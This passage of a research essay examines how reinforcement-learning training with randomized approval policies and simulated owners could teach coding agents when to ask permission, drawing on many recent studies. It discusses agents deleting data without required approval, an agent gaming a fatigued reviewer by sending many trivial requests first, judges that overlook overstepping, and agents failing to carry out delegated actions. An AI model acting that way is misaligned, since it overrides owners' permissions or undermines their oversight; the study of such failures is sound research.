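The agent asks the owner a question when the expected gain in reward from the answer exceeds the penalty for asking. At *p* = 0.1, a present owner's answer raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4, and the penalty is 0.1. At *p* = 0.3, the answer raises it from 0.35 to 0.7, a gain of 0.35.

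A simpler rule, asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold, ignores the stakes. An agent that is 90% sure the table is unwanted should ask if a wrong deletion loses 4, but not if a backup reduces the loss to 0.5, since the expected harm is then 0.05. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses worth 10. With a small penalty per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all their tasks and question penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method involves no training and relies on the model's own probability estimates. The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models.

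Their formula assumes that somebody answers. If the owner is present with probability *h*, a question costs *k* when answered, and an unanswered one costs *w*, the agent should ask when

*h* × (VoI − *k*) > (1 − *h*) × *w*

This gives the one-in-seven figure above. When an unanswered question stalls the run, *w* is everything the agent could have earned by acting, so the uninformed agent at *p* = 0.1 doesn't ask.

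Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, build availability into a fuller model, in which a person is free in each period with probability *a*. An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, search old records, or get on with other parts of the task. Once it has asked, and if it has nothing else to do, it should keep searching as long as

*q* × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *q* is now the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time, *w* is the cost of one period's delay and *c* is the cost of a search. The average wait is 1/*a* periods, so the less often the person checks in, the longer the agent should go on looking. With η = *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, an agent whose owner is free half the time should stop when the chance of success falls to about 3%. If the owner is free a tenth of the time, it should continue until the chance is below 1%.

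In the same model, an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because the owner can answer while the work continues. For one set of parameter values, an agent with nothing else to do should search before asking when the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. With one unit of other work left, it should ask immediately in that range. In the database example, the agent could ask about the table and keep merging duplicate rows. An unanswered question therefore earns 0 because the harness halts while it waits, and a harness that didn't halt would change which behavior is best.

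Wang and colleagues treat each period's availability as independent, so their agent learns nothing from silence about the next period. In the database example, the agent can infer from silence that the owner is away for the whole run. Real owners probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Wang and colleagues also prove that when several agents share one person, no priority computed from a single task can always identify which question the person should answer first, so the other agents' questions are another part of the context that an agent may be unable to see.

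The best choice also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. If the owner could restore the table at a total penalty of 0.3, deleting it at *p* = 0.1 would earn 0.87, which is better than the 0.8 from asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on ambiguous questions, both when the assistant's first answer was final and when the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, only their value-of-information method needed fewer clarifications (questions and corrections combined) when the user could make corrections. The other methods, including one that fine-tuned the model to ask questions, needed more. This is direct evidence, though from one small model, that a model can learn to ask without learning to adjust when the rules of the interaction change.

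A question's value is easier to measure in a constructed task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) poses each decision as an optimization problem, and a solver computes how much worse the plan could be if a particular fact stayed unknown, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. A simulated database could allow the same precision, since its designer knows which tables the owner wants.

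### Settings the agent has not met

Training covers only some of the settings an agent will meet. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show that this limits the agent even when it can see everything relevant. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so following the map is always best. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better.

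A robot may have a map that contains the answer but not know how to read it, because it hasn't learned to read all maps. Ghosh and colleagues model this as uncertainty about which of many possible worlds the agent is in, given what it saw in training. Each test episode is then like an episode with a hidden context. They prove that if the agent's prior assumptions are right, the policy that does best under this uncertainty also has the highest expected reward in new contexts. Such a policy generally needs memory, because events in the episode help reveal which world the agent is in. The best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random. The best policy for new contexts may take an action that isn't the best choice in any of the possible worlds, because it does well on average across them.

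An unfamiliar permission label presents the same problem. Suppose the agent can look up a label in the harness's documentation, which reduces its reward by 0.05. If it already understands every label in training, looking one up only lowers its reward, so training discourages it. In a new product with a differently named mode, the agent may interpret the label correctly only with probability *r*. At *p* = 0.1, and with unanswered questions stalling the run, the expected reward is 0.4*r* + 0.25 if the agent acts on its own reading and 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6 if it looks the label up. Looking it up is therefore better when *r* is below 0.875. To learn to look up unclear labels, the agent needs some training episodes that contain them.

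Ghosh and colleagues also found that training on too few contexts can make an agent worse at handling new ones. When they trained a standard algorithm on only 50 levels of a maze game, its performance on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. Training several linked policies on overlapping subsets of the levels avoided the decline. A language model should be much less uncertain about a new permission notice than the maze agent was about a new level, because it starts with some understanding of the wording. That should reduce the danger, which would otherwise look serious because Codex's two controls have only nine combinations of the values listed earlier.

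*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports earlier experiments in which agents with direct access to their context did not always do better than agents that were trained on the same variety of contexts but could not see it.

### Why learning can miss the adaptive policy

An agent can't learn that asking questions helps if it never asks any. Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the agent asks in 1% of attempts, only about 4% of groups of four contain a question, and the rest provide no training signal about asking. If the owner is present half the time, only about 2% of groups contain an answered question.

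In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to answer questions about financial tables. They first used example conversations that included clarifying questions, but the model never asked one in tests. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded questions whose answers made the correct result more likely. That reward didn't score attempts without a question, so they added a bonus for asking when the request was ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it was clear. The final model asked questions on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without the bonus, it asked on far fewer of the ambiguous ones. The bonus required knowing in advance which requests were ambiguous. A simulator for approval settings has similar information, since it tracks whether the owner is present. The bonus can only reinforce asking if the model already asks sometimes,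 because attempts in a group with no questions all get the same penalty.

Similar prompts are another obstacle to adapting. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of steps from a text-based household simulation, updated the model on one step, and measured how its behavior changed on the other. The update often carried over, especially when the two steps involved the same action. They call this gradient coupling and show that it can make the model more likely to take a bad action in one situation because the same action was good in a similar one.

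Two prompts that differ only in one line about the owner's presence are extremely similar. Consider an agent that almost always deletes the table, at *p* = 0.1. With the owner present, asking earns 0.3 more than deleting. With nobody there, asking stalls the run and earns 0.5 less. If a fraction δ of each update carries over to the other prompt, the net push toward asking a present owner is roughly 0.3 − 0.5δ. When δ is above 0.6, this is negative, and the agent stops asking in both settings before it has learned to tell them apart. This extrapolates from the result of Liu and colleagues, who did not test approval settings.

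A time-out penalty of only 0.05 prevents this particular problem, since 0.3 − 0.05δ is always positive. The agent can then make the opposite error and ask too often in unattended runs, but that mistake is less serious.

How quickly an agent adapts also depends on its initial behavior. Liu and colleagues calculate that the corrective pressure on a flawed action is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the probability of taking it. The pressure is strongest at *x* = 0.5 and about 25 times weaker at 0.99. A model that almost always deletes tables without asking at the start of training would therefore change slowly, even if asking clearly earned more reward.

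Rare settings contribute little to the average reward. If the owner is present in one episode out of a hundred, learning to ask at *p* = 0.1 raises the average by only 0.003, even though some users may stay at the keyboard all day. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, show how easily rarely needed behavior disappears. Their model has to work out which item a shopper means. The reward is 1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 per question. Only 162 of the 11,082 real training episodes require exactly three questions, and two-thirds require none. In one of five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the test episodes that needed more, yet its average reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.938 before reinforcement learning.

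Across all five runs, models trained with GRPO got the right item with the right number of questions in 25% of the three-question episodes, compared with 48% before training. There were only 48 such test episodes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoided the decline by freezing the language model and training only a small component that uses a running list of the remaining possible items to choose between asking and answering. This approach reached 56%.

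An agent can also respond to the setting for the wrong reason. In the shopping task, a clear request comes with a list of one item and an ambiguous request with a longer list. After training on examples, the model asked a question in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one, but it could have done so by checking the length of the list. Randomized approval settings could contain similar clues. If every attended training episode has the word `on-request` in the prompt and every unattended one has `never`, an agent can score perfectly by matching those words. It would then wait for an answer whenever it saw `on-request`, even if the owner had left that policy on and gone home for the night.

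## How would a training run with randomized settings be built?

Developers already use most of the parts of such a run, though in separate projects. Together they make a procedure of seven steps:

1. Draw a setting *s* from a list of valid combinations. Roboticists routinely draw physical parameters this way. Doing it for approval settings is a design inference.
2. Describe the setting in the agent's instructions, in wording that varies between episodes. The description is established practice in products such as Codex. The varied wording is a design inference from the random textures used in robot vision.
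3. Configure the harness to enforce the permissions and to pass approval requests on. Products do this already. Changing the configuration for each training episode is a design inference.
4. Attach a simulated user who approves, refuses, answers late or never answers. Simulated users are established practice: *AutoForge* (2025) includes one in reinforcement learning and discards episodes in which the simulated user made a mistake. Making that user unavailable at times is a design inference for training.
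5. Run the task several times under the same setting. This is established practice. In *TRACE* (2026), for example, all attempts in a group start from an identical state.
6. Score the task and, separately, whether the agent respected the setting. Automatic task scores are established practice, while the separate score for the setting is mostly a design inference.
7. Update the model toward the attempts that scored better than others in their group. This is established practice.

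UserVille, which varies the simulated users, and KAT-Coder, which varies the harness, are partial precedents for steps 3 and 4.

### Keeping the prompt, harness and score consistent

The setting *s* affects the prompt, the harness, the simulated user and the grader. The training system can keep all four consistent by generating them from a single record of *s*, so that the prompt never requires an approval that the grader doesn't check for.

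If the harness blocks every unapproved deletion without penalizing the agent, the agent has no reason to avoid attempting one. The grader should therefore penalize blocked attempts too. Some episodes should also include a tool that the harness doesn't guard, like the outside database tool in the earlier example, so that an unapproved deletion succeeds and only the grader detects it.

The prompt can leave out whether the owner is available, as real harnesses usually do, or give a hint that may be wrong, such as the owner's usual working hours. The prompt should always include the correct approval rule, or the agent will learn to second-guess it.

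Some combinations of settings leave the agent with no acceptable way to succeed. Suppose approval is mandatory, nobody is there to give it, and the grader rewards only a finished cleanup. Every attempt that follows the rule scores 0, and if the harness lets the agent act without approval, only attempts that break the rule can score. Developers can drop this combination or, better, add a fallback, such as partial credit for leaving the table in place and reporting it. Unattended runs that require approval also occur in real use, so the agent needs practice with the fallback.

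Other combinations are redundant. Codex's three sandbox modes, three approval policies and three kinds of availability (prompt, late and absent) make 27 settings. Under `never`, the agent doesn't ask for approval, so availability makes no difference and only 21 distinct settings remain. Developers also have to sample each one often enough for the agent to learn from it.

### Late answers and owners who leave

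An owner may answer the agent's first question and leave before the second. The simulator can model this by randomly choosing, at the start of the episode, when the owner will be present. Without episodes in which the owner leaves partway through, an agent could learn that an owner who answers once will always answer again.

An answer can also arrive after the agent has continued without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a late answer helps. They removed a necessary detail from 84 task descriptions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps an agent with full instructions would need. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro).

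| Tasks and missing detail | Answer at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| MCP-Atlas, the goal | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas, which data to use | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, the goal | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, which data to use | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Early answers helped most, but in code repair even an answer 90% of the way through was clearly better than none. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 pairs of task and model, and the models, such as GPT-5.2, are now old.

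These results suggest measuring a simulated user's delay in agent steps, since a ten-minute wait matters little if the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime. But they concern missing facts, and permission may stay useful for longer. An agent that sets the suspicious table aside can delete it as easily at the end of the job as at the start. To learn to postpone the deletion, the agent needs a harness that lets it keep working while a request is pending.

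### How real people answer

A simulated owner who always gives the right answer would teach the agent that approval makes any action safe. Prompting a language model to play the owner doesn't solve this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people and finds the simulators too cooperative and too uniform, which inflates the agents' success rates. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes role-playing models as poor substitutes for people.

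For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (the categories overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts.

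In the same survey, 69% of respondents were less likely to allow an agent to delete files than to grant other requests, and 23% would never allow deletion. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it themselves. A simulated owner therefore needs to be able to give answers other than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that let users edit an action before approving it or attach comments to an approval.

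Frequent approval prompts encourage people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

In an experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. People who first set standing rules approved 67% of the excessive actions that their rules referred back to them. For the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the figures were 35% and 59%. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made people more permissive. When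 setting rules, participants chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" in 114 of 140 cases, so a realistic training distribution would include many settings that require approval.

The information in a request also affects whether people approve it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests shown in a conventional prompt and 24% of those shown in a prompt that explained the consequences. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, so most of the improvement came from the added information.

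Suppose the database's owner makes errors at these rates, and the chance *p* that the table matters is 0.1. With the payoffs used earlier, asking a perfect owner earns 0.8 and deleting without asking earns 0.5. With a conventional prompt, asking the fallible owner earns

0.9 × 0.917 − 0.1 × 0.55 × 4 − 0.1 ≈ 0.51

With the more informative prompt, it earns about 0.58. An agent trained only on outcomes would then have almost no reason to ask. The penalty for skipping a required approval therefore has to be separate from the penalty for a bad deletion. The calculation also suggests making the simulated owner's accuracy depend on what the agent explains, so the agent gains from writing clear requests.

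Fatigue is harder to model. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a simple formula for the reliability of a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests and has capacity *C*:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then declines to the floor of 0.2 at request 65. In Turan's simulation with this capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The curve is an assumption that nobody has fitted to real reviewers, and the approval rates above suggest that even a fresh reviewer makes many mistakes.

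The agent could also exploit a simulated owner who tires. If approval frees the agent of all responsibility for the outcome, it could get more reward by sending dozens of trivial requests before the one that matters. A small reward deduction for every request would discourage this, as would a penalty for harmful deletions that still applies, at least in part, after an approval.

### Proactivity-Gym

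The most complete model of an approver is in Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment for testing agents that start useful work without being asked. Oh, Do and colleagues built it for *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) to evaluate existing models, and did not train any agents in it.

It contains ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, in areas such as research, travel and shopping. Each scenario has three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes beforehand, the Planner lets the agent prepare work within the stated task, and the Operator delegates specified actions outright. In one scenario, a user called Jordan wants a monitor and a cable for £160. The agent needs the Reviewer's approval even to save a purchase plan. The Planner lets it save the plan but not place the order, and the Operator lets it do both. All three require approval before the agent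 files a claim for a replacement or a price adjustment.

Every approval request has to list the proposed actions. A rule-based program then approves, declines or defers the request according to those actions, the simulated time, the type of user, earlier decisions and the user's current trust in the agent. It doesn't approve actions it doesn't recognize. If several actions need approval together and the request omits one, the program approves none of them.

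A language model only puts the decision into words. The environment checks the agent's actions against the recorded decision, so a carelessly worded reply can't grant extra permission. While the user is asleep or otherwise unreachable, the simulator delivers no messages and decides no requests. A training run could use this design almost unchanged and add the human error rates to the rules.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in up to three harnesses each, for a total of 23 configurations, with 90 runs per configuration. They scored the quality of the work from 0 to 100. They also checked whether the agent went as far as the user wanted, such as preparing material privately, suggesting an action or carrying it out. In each scenario, two tasks competed for limited time or resources, and the agent had to start the urgent one and explicitly postpone the other.

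Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average quality score of 65.1. It chose the right degree of initiative in 52% of tasks and handled the competing tasks correctly in 52% of runs. The other models chose the right degree of initiative in 39% to 51% of tasks and handled the competing tasks correctly less than 20% of the time. More reasoning improved the work but had little effect on initiative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest reasoning effort raised quality from 50.0 to 58.9, while agreement with the user's preference rose only from 51% to 54%.

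Many errors came from doing too little. In 77% of cases where the user had delegated an action, the agents ended without a valid attempt at it. A reward that only punished overstepping would make this worse.

Oh and colleagues also showed 14 scenarios to 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models. When two agents produced equally good work, participants preferred the one that respected the user's wishes about approval in 88% of comparisons. When an agent that had behaved well violated those wishes once, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the work was correct. When the agent behaved well again, trust rose by only 1.27 points. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final choice as appropriate.

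Participants minded overstepping more than excessive caution. When the user required approval, participants chose incomplete work with approval over complete work without it in 68% of comparisons. When the user had delegated the action, they chose incomplete work from an agent that acted as instructed over complete work from one that asked first only 15% of the time. This supports penalizing an agent more for acting without a required approval than for asking an unnecessary question.

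They also valued work done while the user was away. Only 27% would accept correct help that competed with what the user was doing, but 98% would accept overnight help that needed correction in the morning. An agent that does nothing in unattended runs would therefore waste an opportunity.

### Why a general judge is a poor source of reward

Two language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, rated how far a user would trust each agent in Proactivity-Gym. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the work, but only 0.23 with whether the agent had taken as much initiative as the user wanted. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, even though it chose the wrong degree of initiative in almost half of its tasks.

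This is only indirect evidence that judges overlook overstepping, because the judges' ratings barely reflected mismatches in either direction and the agents often did too little. The comparison with the human participants is also inexact, since the humans rated scripted stories and the judges rated actual runs. Even so, a reward based on such ratings would be risky, because an agent that deleted the table without permission and finished the cleanup neatly could score about as well as one that asked first.

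A program can check authorization by searching the log for an earlier approval that covers each consequential action. When approvers are absent, it can use a rule from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, that silence, a pending request or an ambiguous reply doesn't count as consent. A language model can still grade the quality of the work, which is harder to check with a program.

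The score also has to detect an agent that never acts. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) runs each of 100 retail cases twice, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. The three models tested completed 96 to 100 of the approved actions and none of the rejected ones. Models already handle a clear yes or no this well, so training should probably focus on unanswered requests, partial approvals and unguarded tools.

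### Comparing attempts within a group

GRPO, as explained earlier, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If *Rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i* and *R̄* is the group's average, the attempt's advantage is

*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − *R̄*

A negative advantage makes the actions in that attempt less likely. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the owner is present in four of a group's eight attempts at the database task, and the agent acts correctly in all eight. At *p* = 0.1, it asks the owner in the attended attempts, for an average reward of 0.8, and deletes the table in the unattended ones, for an average reward of 0.5. The group's mean reward is 0.65, so the unattended deletions have an advantage of −0.15, and the update makes them less likely even though they were correct.

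Over many groups, this error cancels out if the advantage is only centered on the mean. An agent that sometimes leaves the table in unattended attempts earns 0.35 for doing so, which is even further below the mean. Deleting still comes out ahead of leaving by 0.15, as it would in a group of unattended attempts only. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, give the general argument. The probabilities of all actions *a* in a given situation *o* sum to 1, so subtracting an amount *b* that doesn't depend on the chosen action has no effect on the expected update:

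Σ*ₐ* π(*a* | *o*) *b* ∇log π(*a* | *o*) = *b* ∇Σ*ₐ* π(*a* | *o*) = 0

The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, but *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) shows that this only shrinks the expected update, to seven-eighths of its size in a group of eight. Mixing settings therefore adds noise to mean-centered scores but does not bias the direction of the expected update.

The noise can still slow learning. Mao and colleagues trained a program to assign incoming jobs to two servers, where a burst of large jobs could make a good decision look bad. Comparing each result with what was normal for that sequence of jobs cut the variance of the updates 50-fold and raised the final reward by 33%. Developers should draw the setting once per group for a similar reason, so that unattended attempts are compared only with other unattended attempts.

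The benefit isn't guaranteed. Sakib constructs a case in which sharing random conditions makes rewards easier to compare but more than doubles the variance of the updates. In an experiment with a small tool-using model, sharing the same random tool failures within each group raised final success by 5.1 percentage points on average, but the learning curve missed the target set in advance. Sharing random grading errors made almost no difference. Using one setting per group also covers fewer settings, since 64 groups of eight include at most 64 draws instead of 512, but the loss is small with about 21 distinct settings.

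Developers can also split a mixed group by setting before taking the averages, but they shouldn't split it by what the agent did. In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a search agent's attempts only with others that made the same number of searches, and reported gains of up to 11.3 points over GRPO. They call the offset between such categories a bias, but the agent chooses how often to search, whereas the trainer chooses the approval setting. If attempts that asked the owner were compared only with each other, training would get no direct signal about whether asking was worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues blend their scores with the ordinary group comparison, which restores some of that signal.

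Dividing by the standard deviation can introduce a real bias, even when the setting is fixed. Suppose the owner is present, all attempts in a group concern the same table, and half of them delete it without asking while the other half ask:

| What the owner wants | Share of groups | Reward for deleting | Reward for asking | Standardized score for deleting | Standardized score for asking |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
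| Table deleted | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −1 |
| Table kept | 10% | −4 | −0.1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Asking earns more on average, but standardization gives a gain of 0.1 the same weight as a loss of 3.9. Training would then push the agent to delete the table without asking, even though the rewards are correct. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, or by scoring each deletion at its expected value of 0.5, which the simulator can calculate because it has the value of *p*.

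## What have experiments with varied harnesses and varied users found?

Developers have so far varied the harness and the user in separate experiments. Teams that vary the harness want a coding agent to work equally well in every harness, while teams that vary the user want an agent to adapt to each person's preferences. The second goal is much closer to adapting to an approval policy.

### Training in several harnesses

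A model that trains in a single harness can come to depend on its conventions. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, distinguishes three forms of this overfitting:

- Format overfitting: the model relies on one way of writing tool calls, and many more of its calls become unreadable when the format changes.
- Context-structure overfitting: the model relies on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps.
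- Control-flow overfitting: the model relies on the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop, and it plans poorly without those cues.

KwaiKAT therefore used many harnesses during reinforcement learning, which it describes as "a form of domain randomization applied at the environment level". The harnesses differ in three ways. Tool calls may be structured function calls, blocks of code or tagged text. The harness may keep the full history, keep only the latest part or summarize it. The control flow ranges from a loop of acting and observing to explicit stages for planning and self-reflection. The simplest harness is mini-swe-agent, a small open-source program that doesn't compress the history. The others include Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands.

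The team also rewrites details in its training data, such as tool names, output formats and prompt templates, without changing what each tool does. It adds faults such as missing software packages, temporary command failures and truncated output. Automated tests score the result, so the same task can run in every version.

KwaiKAT reports no ablation (a repeat of the training with one component removed) that isolates the effect of varying the harness. Its evaluations used Claude Code by default, which was also one of the training harnesses. The model scored 65.2% on the code-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models compared. A model trained with randomized harnesses can therefore perform well, but the report doesn't show that the randomization helped.

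Permission modes and approval policies are not among the axes varied, although Claude Code and Codex have both. The rewards cover test results, orderly tool use and sound debugging, so they would not train an agent to follow an approval policy.

The AI company Poolside varied the harness during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix that included 1.3 billion tokens from the harnesses OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, about 3% of the roughly 40 billion tokens in each pass. Poolside reports better generalization in internal evaluations but gives no figures. It then ran reinforcement learning only in the harness it ships to customers.

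Poolside also found that reinforcement learning tended to erode the model's obedience to constraints in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a user's request), a result more relevant to approvals. Without explicit training on such constraints, the model earned no reward on more than half of the agentic tasks because it broke a constraint before any of its code was evaluated. Poolside then added generated requirements to its training tasks and fine-tuned the model on transcripts that met those requirements and solved the task. This improved both obedience and the share of tasks solved on an internal version of a coding benchmark.

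The model usually receives its approval policy as a written constraint. Ordinary training on coding tasks could therefore weaken the model's existing habit of asking for approval, and training on examples with many different written constraints is a plausible way to preserve it.

### How well gains carry over between harnesses

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three harnesses. Each run used the same 2,699 coding tasks, and they tested each trained model in the harness it had trained in. They also tested two other models for comparison: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the next version of the base model, and KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which KwaiKAT built from that newer version. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

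| Harness | Qwen3.5 before training | Qwen3.5 after training | Qwen3.6 | KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 | 64.8 |

The gain from training ranged from 5.8 points in Claude Code to 9.4 in OpenCode. The harness also affected how the model's behavior changed. In OpenHands, the average total length of its responses per attempt rose from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, mostly because it took more steps, and the share of attempts in which it reread a file after editing it rose from 74% to 98%. In Claude Code, the average length rose only from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens.

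KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev beat its base model by 3.4 points in Claude Code and 4.2 in OpenCode, but scored 0.4 points lower in OpenHands, a difference of only two tasks out of 500. The result is evidence that a gain in one harness need not appear in another, whatever the training method was. It doesn't show that harness randomization failed. KwaiKAT recommends that method, but its report describes the full model, and the Dev model may have been trained differently. Du and colleagues describe the Dev model's training only as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they say that they can't isolate a cause.

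Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested transfer more broadly. DCAS is a program that translates messages between a harness and a model, so researchers can run almost any model in an unmodified harness. The paper compared four fine-tuned models with the two models they came from, again on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
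| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Qwen3-32B's scores differed by 21 points between its best and worst harnesses, while the gap for the three models fine-tuned from it was between 28 and 44 points. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence. SWE-Lego's score of 8.4% in OpenCode is a clear case of format overfitting, because OpenCode couldn't parse most of its tool calls.

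However, the conclusion depends partly on measuring the gap in points rather than as a share of each model's best score. The untuned Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its best score in its worst harness, while SERA kept 49% and Nex-N1 kept 31%. The fine-tuned models also beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Five of the six OpenHands scores were previously published, which may exaggerate some of the differences. Training in one harness seems to help in others, but by an unpredictable amount.

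Nex-N1 is the most direct evidence on whether variety helps, because it was trained on transcripts in several formats. It did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more than two-thirds in mini-swe-agent. Variety in training evidently doesn't guarantee consistent performance. The comparison doesn't show whether Nex-N1 would have done worse with less variety, because no version was trained on a single format.

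Thangarajah and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 576 successful Claude Code transcripts that began with a written plan. Its score rose by 10 points in Claude Code (from 42.8% to 52.8%), 3.8 points in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 points in OpenCode. They suggest that the model learned a general way of planning, and that it helps most in harnesses similar to the one used in training.

### Sameness across harnesses

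In these studies, an agent is robust if it solves a task equally well in every harness. But adapting to an approval policy means acting differently when the policy changes. An agent that deletes the unused table as readily in Claude Code's Manual mode as in `bypassPermissions` would look consistent in a test of harness transfer, but it would have ignored the difference in permissions that mattered to the database's owner.

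A developer can pursue both aims by varying the tool-call format and the approval policy independently. The format could change between episodes without affecting the policy or the reward, while a change in the policy would alter which actions earn reward.

Du and colleagues exclude timed-out attempts from training because time-outs are usually caused by infrastructure faults. This is sensible for coding tasks, but an agent can also time out while waiting for an absent user. If the developer drops those attempts, the agent never learns that waiting was a mistake. Poolside instead gives timed-out attempts a reward of 0, which would discourage waiting but also penalize the agent for slow machines. A developer training agents with absent users would need to record why each attempt stopped.

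### Training with 20 kinds of user

The closest published test of the proposal is *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It introduces UserVille, an environment in which an agent works for simulated users with different preferences about the agent's questions. The agent either finds the functions in a codebase that need changing or answers difficult research questions by searching documents.

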